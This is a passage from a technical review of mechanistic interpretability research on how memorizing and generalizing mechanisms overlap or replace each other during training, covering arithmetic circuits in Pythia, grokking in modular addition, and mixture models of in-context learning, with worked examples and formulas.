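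By step 23,000, Pythia-6.9B had completed 16% of its training and read about 48 billion tokens. Other mechanisms form much earlier in models of this family. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The attention heads that copy the right name in sentences about Mary and John emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, or roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000. An early arithmetic strategy could therefore have appeared and disappeared before Nikankin and colleagues' first checkpoint. Their method is hard to apply to earlier checkpoints because it relies on problems the model can solve, and there are almost none that early in training.

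Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) provide a little evidence from step 13,000 onward in *Pythia*. They asked the models questions such as "What is 24 times 7?" and counted how often each number had appeared in the training text up to each checkpoint. The gap in accuracy between questions with the most frequent tenth of first numbers and those with the least frequent tenth widened during training. If the model had first relied on stored answers for familiar numbers and then switched to a general method, one might expect the gap to narrow. But a widening gap does not establish that the model stored answers. Heuristics may also work better on familiar numbers, and a gap can widen simply because accuracy on both groups starts near zero.

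### Tracking neurons or tracking functions

The 21% could also come from heuristics that never disappeared but moved to other neurons. Suppose three neurons raise the logits of even answers by these amounts:

| Checkpoint | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

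Neuron 2 rises and falls like a wave. Neurons 2 and 3, the only ones still active at the end, supply 17% of the total at the first checkpoint and 100% at the last. The preference for even answers just grew stronger, but someone who followed only individual neurons might report a wave or a replacement.

Nikankin and colleagues' second test would count Neuron 1's contribution as temporary. A researcher could also use their labels for the other kind of analysis, adding up the contributions of all neurons with the same label at each checkpoint. If the total for a heuristic stays high while its neurons change, the function has moved to other neurons. If the total falls while the totals for other heuristics rise, that is some evidence of a wave. The published averages combine all types of heuristic, so we can't tell from them which of these happened in Pythia-6.9B.

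Tigges and colleagues tracked functions in this way, though for attention heads rather than sums. At each checkpoint, they searched again for the circuit, the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They then scored how closely each head in the circuit matched a known type, such as an induction head, and added up the scores for each type. In Pythia-160M, some heads performed a function and later performed it weakly or not at all, while the model's performance held up. For the sentences about Mary and John, the overall method stayed the same even when different heads carried it out. Tracking individual heads would therefore suggest turnover, even though there is a single lasting mechanism when tracked by function.

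Even a total for each function can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. One of the tasks was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday, help with this task. Their total score eventually fell, but performance did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been doing the job with a larger effect on the logits. The score measures how much a head behaves like a successor head, so it can fall even if the heads' influence doesn't. Adding up contributions to the logits is a better way to measure a function's share.

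### Number representations that grow smoothly, and addition that depends on the seed

*Convergent Evolution* tracks how the dials that models may use for addition developed in a transformer with about 300 million weights as it learned from some 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. The researchers examined the embedding of each number from 0 to 999, which is the list of values the model starts from when it reads that number. They measured how strongly the embeddings repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and how well a simple classifier could use an embedding to find the number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. Both measures rose smoothly during training.

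The second measure is better evidence of a usable representation. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the numbers' overall frequencies, the embeddings still repeated with the same periods, but the classifier did no better than chance. Number frequencies in text have the same periods, so an embedding can pick them up without representing remainders in a usable way. The model trained on the original text also learned addition faster in later training than the one trained on the altered text. This fits the idea that a usable representation helps, although the random replacement must have removed other information about numbers too.

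An embedding does not produce an answer, so it has no share, and these curves alone do not fit any of the four patterns. They show that one component of the dial method can form gradually, which makes it more plausible that the method itself starts gradually. A circuit that uses the component could still appear abruptly.

The researchers trained each of their addition-only models with two random seeds. On sums of numbers with up to nine digits, which span several tokens, accuracy on both training and test problems rose smoothly with either of two optimizers. Only 500,500 possible problems have sums that fit in one token, and the models went through them about a thousand times. On these problems, with the AdamW optimizer, accuracy on new problems jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens for one seed but never rose above chance for the other.

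Such a jump could be a discrete replacement of memorized answers or the visible end of a slower shift between two mechanisms, and we cannot tell which from accuracy alone. The difference between seeds also limits what we can conclude from Pythia-6.9B, since Nikankin and colleagues analyzed a single training run. Averaging over seeds would not help, because the average of the two AdamW runs would level off about halfway between success and failure, unlike either run.

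### Learning the procedure before the small sums

Researchers can follow more of a model's arithmetic when it writes out its working. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained an 86-million-weight model from scratch on 90,000 worked problems in Indonesian. The solutions followed GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that calculates from the largest digit to the smallest and corrects earlier digits when a carry appears. The problems covered all four operations on numbers with up to three digits and made up less than 5% of all such problems.

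Accuracy on new problems stayed below 10% at first, climbed to about 60% in a middle phase, and ended above 80%. Before the climb, the model had already learned which earlier steps each new step depends on. To test this, the researchers blocked its attention to an earlier part of the working and measured how much worse it predicted the next step. If $\Delta$ is the increase in loss, the quantity of interest is

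$$\Gamma = \Delta_{\text{needed step}} - \Delta_{\text{unneeded step}}.$$

$\Gamma$ was already positive before accuracy rose, so the model was using the steps it needed. Its answers were still wrong because it made many mistakes in the small calculations within those steps, and these mistakes carried through to the end. The calculations improved during the middle phase, between about 3,000 and 12,500 training steps. Classifiers also became better, mainly in the last layers, at reading the correct digit from the model's internal activity just before it wrote that digit.

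Lumbantobing and Situngkir compare this to mental arithmetic, in which people retrieve simple results without working them out. The model only partly resembles Siegler's children, who count until they can recall, because it still wrote out the whole procedure and used the recalled digits to fill in the steps. Recall and procedure are therefore parts of one method. A shift from procedure to recall would require the model to start answering correctly without the written steps, which researchers could test by asking for the answer alone at every checkpoint. The classifiers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that writes the right digit more often must represent it more clearly in its last layers. The pattern is again closest to lasting coexistence, with one part forming before the other.

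### The highest digit first

People add from the units upward because each column needs the carry from the column to its right. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, with about 10 million weights, to add four numbers between 0 and 999, with one digit per token, and recorded the error rate for each digit of the answer. The models learned the digits in the opposite order, starting with the thousands, then the hundreds, tens and units. The models kept this learning order when they had to write the answer backward, units first, and each digit's error rate then fell more sharply.

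The explanation that Zhao and colleagues propose uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Mutual information is zero if $X$ and $Y$ are independent. A large hundreds digit in one of the numbers makes a large thousands digit in the sum more likely, so a model can start learning from this relationship immediately. The units digit of one number by itself gives no information about the units digit of the sum, because the other three numbers make every result equally likely. It becomes informative once the carry is known. If the units column produces no carry and one number ends in 7, the sum must end in 7, 8 or 9. The researchers suggest that a model can start learning the lower digits only after it represents some information about carries, which it acquires while learning the higher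 digits.

They tested this by removing the training signal for the thousands digit while leaving the correct digit in the data. Error rates for the other three digits stayed near 90%, the level of random guessing. The learning order also held with other random seeds, in models with up to about 100 million weights, and in Pythia-1B after further training on the same task. The Pythia-1B evidence is the error rate for each digit at one step of training on a single task, so it does not show that digits emerge in this order during ordinary pretraining.

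The sharp drops for individual digits suggest that mechanisms formed abruptly, but the measurements cover only outputs, and no older strategy visibly faded as each digit improved. Learning the digits in sequence is not a series of waves, just as learning different points of grammar isn't, because the digits are separate skills that can all improve together. The models' wrong answers also clustered more and more tightly around the correct sum during training. A single method that becomes more precise would produce the same order of digits as several mechanisms that appear one after another.

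Zhao and colleagues found a pattern closer to a wave when they trained a model to say whether one four-digit number is greater than, less than or equal to another. In a fifth of the training examples, the two numbers were identical. The researchers tested the model on pairs that differ in a single digit, such as 9157 and 1157. The model first learned to compare the thousands digits, became worse at it around step 200, and later recovered. Training runs with two other seeds showed similar temporary setbacks.

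Zhao and colleagues attribute the setback to the model learning when to answer "equal". On 9157 and 1157, the three matching digits favor "equal" while the first digit favors "greater", so here the two tendencies compete to determine the answer. If the number of "equal" answers on such pairs rose and fell along with the errors, that would be a brief wave. If the model instead answered "less" as often as "equal", its comparison of the thousands digits had become less reliable for a while. Counting how often the model gave each wrong answer at every checkpoint would distinguish these possibilities, which the error rate alone does not.

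## Measuring memorizing and generalizing circuits separately in grokking

Accuracy alone could not explain the sudden jump of one addition model in *Convergent Evolution*. Researchers have studied such jumps most closely in grokking, where a network fits its training examples early and generalizes only much later. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic. To see what happens before the jump, researchers need to measure each mechanism separately. Nanda, Chan and colleagues designed two such measurements for modular addition in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), and much of the later work builds on them.

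In modular addition, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 70 and 60 give 17. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each training step used every training pair, so one step was one epoch. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

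By the end of training, the network adds by turning dials, much like the language models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied later. All its dials have 113 marks, but each has its own frequency $k$, and a number $a$ moves the hand forward by $k \times a$ marks. The logit of a candidate answer $c$ is then close to

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each dial. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer.

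A single dial scores the right answer only slightly above the highest-scoring wrong answers. At frequency 14, answers that are off by 8 still have a cosine of 0.998, so the right answer leads by only 0.0015 times the dial's strength. At frequency 35, the cosine for those answers is −0.990. If the network adds the two dials at equal strength, the highest-scoring wrong answers are off by 16, and the lead is about 29 times as large. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed in most detail used five frequencies, which explained 95% of the variance in its logits.

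### One loss for each mechanism

One can split the network's logits for all pairs into waves in $a$ and $b$, just as one can split a sound into pure tones. For the *restricted loss*, Nanda and colleagues kept only a constant and the waves that represent $a+b$ at the five key frequencies. This shows how well the network would do with only the generalizing circuit. For the *excluded loss*, they removed only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. A memorizing circuit should be spread over thousands of waves, so removing a few should hardly affect it. If the excluded loss is low, the network can fit its training data without the generalizing circuit.

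An invented example shows what these losses can reveal. Suppose the memorizing circuit gives its favored answer a lead of $M$ logits over all others, and the generalizing circuit gives the right answer a lead of $G$. On training pairs, both circuits favor the right answer. On new pairs, the memorizing circuit favors a wrong one. The two losses are then

$$L_{\text{train}} = \ln\!\left(1 + 112e^{-(M+G)}\right), \qquad L_{\text{new}} = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{M-G} + 111e^{-G}\right).$$

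The excluded loss is $L_{\text{train}}$ with $G$ set to 0, and the restricted loss is the same formula with $M$ set to 0.

| Checkpoint | $M$ | $G$ | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 4.73 | 12.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.0007 | 0.04 | 1.12 | 4.05 | 0% |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 0.0007 | 1.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 100% |
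| 4 | 0 | 12 | 0.0007 | 4.73 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 100% |

Influence shifts from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing circuit at a constant rate, but the training loss never changes and accuracy on new pairs jumps. Someone who saw only the loss and accuracy columns would conclude that the network had switched from memorizing to generalizing between the second and third checkpoints.

### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

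In the real network, the two losses divided training into three periods.

| Period | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Test performance jumped during cleanup, after the generalizing circuit had formed. For thousands of epochs before that, the network relied increasingly on the key frequencies to fit its training data, while what remained of the memorizing circuit still caused errors on new pairs. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is the gradual strengthening of the generalizing circuit followed by the removal of the memorizing one, rather than a sudden shift.

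Four more networks, trained from different random starts, went through the same periods. All five finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later periods came at different times. The four new networks ended up using three or four frequencies each. Each run's curves were smooth, so averaging over runs cannot explain why the change looks gradual.

Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network, which could hide temporary mechanisms, as could the backward comparison of heuristic neurons in Pythia-6.9B. If the network used a frequency for a while and then dropped it, the excluded loss would treat that frequency as part of memorization. The researchers also tried a version that does not depend on the finished network, in which they removed each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and took the largest resulting loss, and got broadly similar curves.

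The memorizing circuit's contribution rises and falls, and it overlaps with the generalizing circuit's for a long time. Circuit formation alone took 8,000 of the run's 40,000 epochs, or a fifth of the run, while the sample rule for discrete replacement allowed a twentieth. The comparison is rough because losses are not the same as shares, but it clearly favors overlap during the transition.

The end of the run looks more like replacement. The final test loss of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ corresponds to a lead of about 20 logits for the right answer. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, equivalent to adding about 1.2 logits to that lead. Whatever remains outside the generalizing circuit therefore has a small measurable effect but does not change the answers.

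### Why weight decay favors one circuit

The network already answered every training pair correctly at epoch 1,400, so it is not obvious why it kept changing. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose an answer that starts from two opposing pressures. A network with perfect training accuracy can still reduce its loss by scaling up its logits, which makes the right answers more probable but usually requires larger weights. Weight decay pushes the weights down. In effect, training minimizes

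$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights (the square of the "parameter norm") and $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay.

Suppose two circuits produce the same logits on the training examples, but one needs smaller weights. Varma and colleagues call that circuit more *efficient*. If training strengthens the efficient circuit and weakens the other by the same amount, the predictions on the training examples stay the same and the second term shrinks. The loss can therefore keep falling long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

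The size of the training set determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorizing circuit must store each additional example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a generalizing circuit already gives the right answer to the new example and needs no change. Memorizing should be more efficient for a very small training set, and at some critical size the two circuits should be equally efficient.

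A delay also requires the generalizing circuit to develop more slowly than the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues simulated two circuits with adjustable strengths and found the typical late drop in test loss when the generalizing circuit was efficient but slow. When both circuits learned at the same speed, test loss fell immediately. When the generalizing circuit was less efficient, test loss never fell.

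Suppose that, to produce a certain lead, the memorizing circuit needs 1 unit of squared weights per training example and the generalizing circuit needs 1,000 units in total. The crossing point is then at 1,000 examples, where both circuits need the same amount. With 500 examples, the memorizing circuit needs half as much as the generalizing circuit, and with 3,800 it needs 3.8 times as much. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles both penalties, so it does not move the crossing point.

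The cheaper circuit need not take over completely, though. A theorem in the same paper covers circuits that give identical logits on the training data. It depends on a number $\kappa$, which describes how fast a circuit's output grows with its weights: multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$. In a simple network without bias terms, $\kappa$ is the number of layers. If $\kappa$ is less than 2, doubling a circuit's output more than doubles its cost, so the cheapest solution uses both circuits, with strengths proportional to

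$$\left(P^2\right)^{-\kappa/(2-\kappa)},$$

where $P^2$ is a circuit's cost at a standard output. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, every circuit but the most efficient gets a strength of zero. In the invented example, the generalizing circuit would end up with these shares of the combined strength:

| Training examples | $\kappa = 1$ | $\kappa = 1.5$ | $\kappa = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33% | 11% | 0% |
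| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | All or nothing |
| 3,800 | 79% | 98% | 100% |

The efficiency argument is therefore compatible with either picture of the final state. In their simulation, Varma and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1.2 and gave the memorizing circuit twice the norm of the generalizing one. Under the theorem, the lowest-loss solution is then a mixture of 89% generalizing and 11% memorizing, although its test performance would look like complete generalization. The theorem describes only this lowest-loss solution, which a network may take a very long time to reach.

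### Losing generalization again

Varma and colleagues first tested how the size of the weights each circuit needs depends on the size of the training set. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize, and others on enough data that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the generalizing circuit. To reach the same logits, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, while the generalizing ones did not. Results varied widely between random starts, and some memorizing networks needed smaller weights than the generalizing ones.

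A more surprising prediction is that a network should lose its ability to generalize if the training set shrinks below the critical size. The researchers trained networks on all the pairs, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from near-perfect to near zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. They call this *ungrokking*. This threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, and most of their other tasks gave similar results. Networks often forget an old task while learning a new one, but here the researchers only removed examples. A network that already generalized to every pair had probably memorized little, so ungrokking presumably involves building a memorizing circuit as well as reweighting.

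Near the critical size, a network might also settle on a lasting mixture of the memorizing and generalizing circuits and reach only middling accuracy, which the researchers call *semi-grokking*. The theory allows this but does not require it. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended at middling accuracy, including one that reached 83%. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. In one run with 1,532 training pairs, test accuracy rose to about 55% at epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million epochs and then rose to 100%.

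In the same run, test loss rose again at epoch 32 million, after full generalization, although the training set had not changed. Varma and colleagues do not know why. Checkpoints that stopped at epoch 20 million would not have shown this rise. Because this is a single run that the researchers picked as an illustration, we can't tell how common such late rises are, or whether the memorizing circuit was responsible.

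How much training data produces a mixture also depends on where the network starts. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs ended near 70% accuracy, while networks that already generalized fell to that level only when the researchers cut their training set to between 800 and 1,000 pairs. This resembles hysteresis, the lag that Jansen and van der Maas looked for in children doing the balance scale task, so the exchange may have some properties of a discontinuous transition. However, the networks trained from scratch may not have finished changing, in which case longer training would shrink the difference.

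To follow the two circuits within a run, Varma and colleagues measured how much of the right answer's logit came from dials of any frequency and attributed the rest to memorization. In one run, the dials' part was the larger by about epoch 1,500, but test loss did not begin to fall until epoch 3,500. Some of this gap may come from the method. Both circuits favor the same answers on training pairs, so the dials' part includes some of the memorizing circuit's contribution. The measure also ignores the logits of wrong answers, so it misses how the memorizing circuit harms predictions on new pairs. When one mechanism is defined as whatever another leaves unexplained, any error in measuring the other also distorts the estimate of the one defined as the remainder.

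### Sparse and dense subnetworks

The exchange looks more abrupt in sparse parity, the task on which Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained small networks in *A Tale of Two Circuits*. Each input is a list of 40 values, all either 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of three of them. The network must learn from 1,000 examples which three matter.

The researchers looked for the smallest group of neurons that could reproduce all the network's predictions, removing the neurons with the smallest incoming weights first. Early in training this group was large. When test accuracy jumped, it shrank to six or eight of the network's 1,000 neurons. These neurons had been no stronger than the others until shortly before the jump, when their weights grew rapidly while most other neurons' weights decayed. After the jump, the small group alone matched the full network's predictions on test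 data, while the rest of the network matched those predictions less and less well.

This is closer to discrete replacement than modular addition is. Some of the abruptness comes from the measure. The network's prediction is either 1 or −1, so the measure misses the effect of a group of neurons that pushes an answer in the right direction without changing it. But the neurons' weights aren't limited to two values, and they also changed late and fast. How long two mechanisms overlap during grokking therefore seems to depend on the task.

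Merrill and colleagues also warn that the early, dense network is "not exactly memorizing". Before the jump, a transformer they trained on modular addition already answered some new pairs correctly. Its accuracy matched the fraction of test pairs it could solve by swapping the two numbers and recalling the answer. On division, where the order matters, accuracy was near zero. Recall with swapping may therefore be a separate strategy, and researchers can test for it by scoring new pairs separately according to whether the swapped pair was in the training set. It cannot explain the 55% plateau in Varma and colleagues' semi-grokking run. That network trained on 12% of all pairs, so swapping would have solved only about 12% of the new ones.

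### Competition among frequencies

There is also competition within the generalizing circuit. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied which frequencies a network ends up using for modular addition. Before training, the random embeddings of the numbers contained every possible frequency (29 in arithmetic modulo 59, for example) at roughly similar strength. After training, only three to five remained and the others had faded almost to zero.

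Frequencies that were stronger at the start were more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial strength and survival rate. To test whether initial strength affected survival, the researchers changed the strength of one frequency before training. It survived almost every time when they made it much stronger than the rest, but rarely when they made it much weaker. Frequencies that grew faster, or shrank more slowly, in the first few steps also had an advantage. Larger embeddings allowed more frequencies to survive, which fits the idea that they compete for limited room.

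The surviving frequencies also work in combination. When Ding and colleagues kept only one frequency, the network could not do the task. With two, the loss was still considerably high, and with three it was close to zero. This is consistent with a single frequency giving the correct answer only a narrow lead over other answers. By the tests for complete strategies, the surviving frequencies are parts of one method rather than competing ways of adding.

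These results also make circuit formation harder to distinguish from reweighting. The frequencies are present in the embeddings from the start, so training them is a kind of reweighting. But the later layers still have to learn to combine the dials. Nanda and colleagues' losses include that step, because they measure each frequency's effect on the logits.

### Which model sizes grok

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied when a network memorizes before it generalizes. They measured how long transformers of many sizes take to fit random answers with the same information content as the training set, and how long they take to generalize on modular division. If a model generalizes faster than it can memorize, there should be no grokking delay.

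Small models generalized without delay. As models grew, the time needed to memorize fell faster than the time needed to generalize, and the two curves crossed near the size at which all ten random starts began to show a delay. Across ten primes, the rank correlation between the predicted and observed sizes was 0.988, although the delay usually began in models about a third smaller than predicted. From the same curves, Song and Ye predicted that no model size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. They found five exceptions at primes between 173 and 191, but no size they tried grokked consistently at 193, 197 or 199.

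Enough capacity to memorize the training set is evidently not sufficient to delay generalization. Song and Ye estimate that their models can store about 0.785 bits per weight. With a prime of 113, the answers to half of the division problems contain about 43,300 bits, so a model needs roughly 55,000 weights to store them. Some models with enough capacity to store their whole training set still generalized without delay. This supports the role that Varma and colleagues give to learning speed. It also means that a long overlap between memorizing and generalizing depends on the combination of model and data, and some combinations may have little or no overlap. However, Song and Ye measured only accuracy, so they could have missed a brief or partial memorizing circuit in the small models. Memorization may also have affected their generalization times, since both can happen in the same run.

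### A late jump without a new mechanism

A late jump does not necessarily mean that a new mechanism has taken over. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on invented facts that could be combined in two steps, as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" combine to give the birth year of Barack's wife. Training included all 40,000 facts, but its two-step questions left out 5% of them. The models were tested on two-step questions that used those 5%.

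The models fitted their training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, they began to represent the connecting person (Michelle, in the example) in their middle layers when answering questions about withheld facts. Their answers to those questions stabilized only after a million steps. But on two-step questions built from the other facts, the connecting person appeared in the middle layers before grokking. He and colleagues conclude that the reasoning path forms early and that grokking gradually brings the remaining facts into it. When they added training questions that used every withheld fact in both positions, the models reached the same result within 300,000 steps.

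If a strategy's share is the fraction of questions it answers, then an existing strategy is spreading to more questions, and the late jump is the last stage of that spread. But the evidence for a single path is weaker than the paper's word "identical" suggests. The researchers decoded the middle layers as if they were the model's output and checked whether the connecting person appeared, which could happen with two different mechanisms.

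The same method revealed what the researchers call "fake" grokking. When they added training questions that used the withheld facts only in the second step, test accuracy still rose late, but the connecting person did not appear in the middle layers. These models could later learn new facts but not combine them. Models with the usual path could often use a new fact in the first step, but they also failed when it came second. A late rise in accuracy can therefore come from different mechanisms, and testing how models use new facts is one way to distinguish them.

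### Data that require both rules and facts

In modular addition, one rule gives the right answer to every question, so a network loses nothing by discarding its memorized answers. Language requires both rules and memorization, since an English speaker can form "jumped" by rule but has to remember "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a simple mathematical version of this situation. A fixed rule labels most training examples 1 or −1, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ get a random label. Nothing in the data marks which labels are random. The learner must recall the random labels it has seen and also apply the rule to new examples.

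The rule cannot replace memory here, because it gives the wrong label for half of the random examples. If $\varepsilon$ is 10%, then 5% of the training labels contradict the rule. This violates the efficiency theorem's assumption that the two circuits give the same logits on the training data, so the less efficient mechanism can persist.

Farné and colleagues show that a simple linear classifier has to trade off following the rule against storing exceptions. Kernel methods, which compare each new input with all the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity, can do better. In the type of kernel they analyze, one component follows the rule and another is flexible enough to store exceptions, and the balance between them determines how well the kernel does each. At $\varepsilon$ = 10% and about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, a well-balanced kernel recalled every random label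 and was wrong on 20.8% of new examples, only 0.7 percentage points more than the best possible rule learner's 20.1%.

This fits lasting coexistence, since the solution with the lowest loss contains both components, so further training does not favor removing either. Farné and colleagues analyze the final solution and not the path toward it, so their result does not establish overlapping waves. Their calculations use random inputs and fixed kernels, though they saw a similar trade-off with real images of cats, dogs and cars. Deeper networks, which learn their own representations, recalled the facts with less damage to generalization.

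A researcher with checkpoints from such a task could measure memorization on the random training examples and rule learning on new examples. If recall of the random examples stayed high as rule learning improved, the memorizing mechanism would have persisted. This test is impossible with modular addition, because every memorized answer also follows the rule.

### From modular addition to larger models

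Nanda and colleagues could calculate their two losses only because they had worked out how the finished network adds. For most tasks that language models perform, nobody has such a complete description, so researchers have no short list of waves to keep or remove. The arithmetic circuits in Llama and Pythia are better understood than most, but accounts of how they work still differ.

The training data are also unusually repetitive. By the end of circuit formation, the modular-addition network had gone through each training pair 9,400 times. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network on five-digit addition with new problems at every step, and it showed no gap between training and test loss. When they limited it to 700 problems, grokking appeared. Language models see most training passages far fewer times, so they are less likely to go through a period in which memorized answers cover an entire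 task, although they may still memorize frequent or repeated material.

Small tasks may also exaggerate how completely one mechanism replaces another. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation relies on having one fast, inefficient group of circuits and one slow, efficient group, with nothing in between. They expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. Training would then have more intermediate stages and no single moment of cleanup, which is closer to what Chan and colleagues found when language models compared countries. Real data also commonly contains exceptions to rules, so memorizing mechanisms stay useful.

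The grokking experiments are therefore stronger evidence about what can happen than about what usually happens. They show that an abrupt jump in accuracy can follow thousands of steps of gradual change from one mechanism to another, so a jump in a language model's accuracy does not by itself show that one mechanism suddenly replaced another. When the mechanism for a task isn't known in detail, researchers can still work out what a pure memorizer and a pure generalizer would answer and compare the network's answers with both, as later work on in-context learning does.

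## Estimating shares with a mixture model of in-context learning

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) estimated the shares of a memorizing and a generalizing strategy in small transformers by comparing the networks' outputs with the exact predictions of each strategy. Their paper, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, also proposes a formula for how the shares change during training.

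Their simplest task uses imaginary urns of colored balls, each with its own random mix of colors. For each training run, the researchers first create a fixed set of 4 to 4,096 urns, and they call the number of urns the *task diversity*. For every training sequence, a program picks one urn at random and draws balls from it, putting each ball back before the next draw. The network has to predict each ball's color from the colors drawn before it, with no label identifying the urn.

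The exact predictions for the memorizing strategy come from a *memorizing predictor*, which works from a list of the training urns. It calculates how likely each urn was to produce the balls drawn so far, then averages the urns' mixes with those likelihoods as weights:

$$P_M(k) = \frac{\sum_d w_{d,k}\,\ell_d}{\sum_d \ell_d}, \qquad \ell_d = \prod_j w_{d,j}^{\,n_j}.$$

Here $w_{d,k}$ is the proportion of color $k$ in urn $d$, and $n_j$ is the number of balls of color $j$ so far.

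The *generalizing predictor* has no list. It uses only the distribution that the urns came from, in which every mix is equally likely. The best prediction is then the observed frequency after adding one imaginary ball of each color:

$$P_G(k) = \frac{n_k + 1}{n + m},$$

where $n$ is the number of balls so far and $m$ is the number of colors. This works equally well for urns that were not in training.

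Suppose there are only two colors and two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 30%. The predictors then give these chances that the next ball is red:

| Balls so far | Memorizing | Generalizing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 blue | 31% | 20% |
| 30 red, 70 blue | 30% | 30% |
| 50 red, 50 blue | 30% | 50% |

After three blue balls, the memorizing predictor already favors the 30% urn, so it has a lower loss on sequences from the training urns. After 100 balls typical of that urn, the predictors agree. They differ most on the last prompt, which neither training urn is likely to produce.

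The memorizing predictor needs stored urns and evidence from the prompt about which of them is being drawn from. Since both predictors use the prompt, the distinction between them is not the same as that between in-context and in-weights learning.

### Placing a checkpoint between two predictors

To summarize which predictor a checkpoint resembles more, Wurgaft and colleagues use *relative distance*:

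$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right).$$

Here $h$ stands for the network's predictions, $G$ and $M$ stand for those of the generalizing and memorizing predictors, and $d$ measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. $R$ is 0 if the network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 if it matches the memorizing one. If a network gives red a 35% chance after 50 red and 50 blue balls, it is 15 points from the generalizing predictor and 5 from the memorizing one. The predictors are 20 points apart, so $R$ is 0.75.

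A network that gave red a 90% chance would get an $R$ of 0, the same as a perfect generalizer, although it is far from both predictors. The distances should therefore appear alongside $R$.

When $d$ is the squared error, as in the researchers' regression task, $R$ has an exact meaning. Write the network's predictions as

$$h = G + t(M - G) + e,$$

where $e$ is the part that no mixture of the two predictors can reproduce. Both squared distances contain the same $|e|^2$, which cancels, leaving $R = t$. Relative distance is then the weight on the memorizing predictor in the best-fitting mixture, however poor that fit is.

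This helps to explain a disagreement about long training. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues argued that above a certain task diversity, further training only brings a network closer to the generalizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on 256 and 512 regression tasks and found that they moved closer to both predictors, while relative distance rose, indicating a shift toward memorizing. This can happen if $e$ shrinks while $t$ grows. Someone who measured only the distance from the generalizing predictor would conclude that the network was settling on generalization, even though the generalizing predictor's share was slowly falling.

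Task diversity largely determined which predictor the networks resembled. Networks trained on few urns ended up close to the memorizing predictor, and those trained on many stayed close to the generalizing one. At intermediate diversity, networks first resembled the generalizing predictor and later the memorizing one. This loss of a strategy with further training is called transience, and here the order is the reverse of that in grokking.

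### A formula for the shares

Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's predictions as a weighted average,

$$h = p\,M + (1-p)\,G,$$

where $p$ is the share of the memorizing predictor. The share comes from the log-odds $\eta$ through the same S-shaped function as in the regression on country comparisons:

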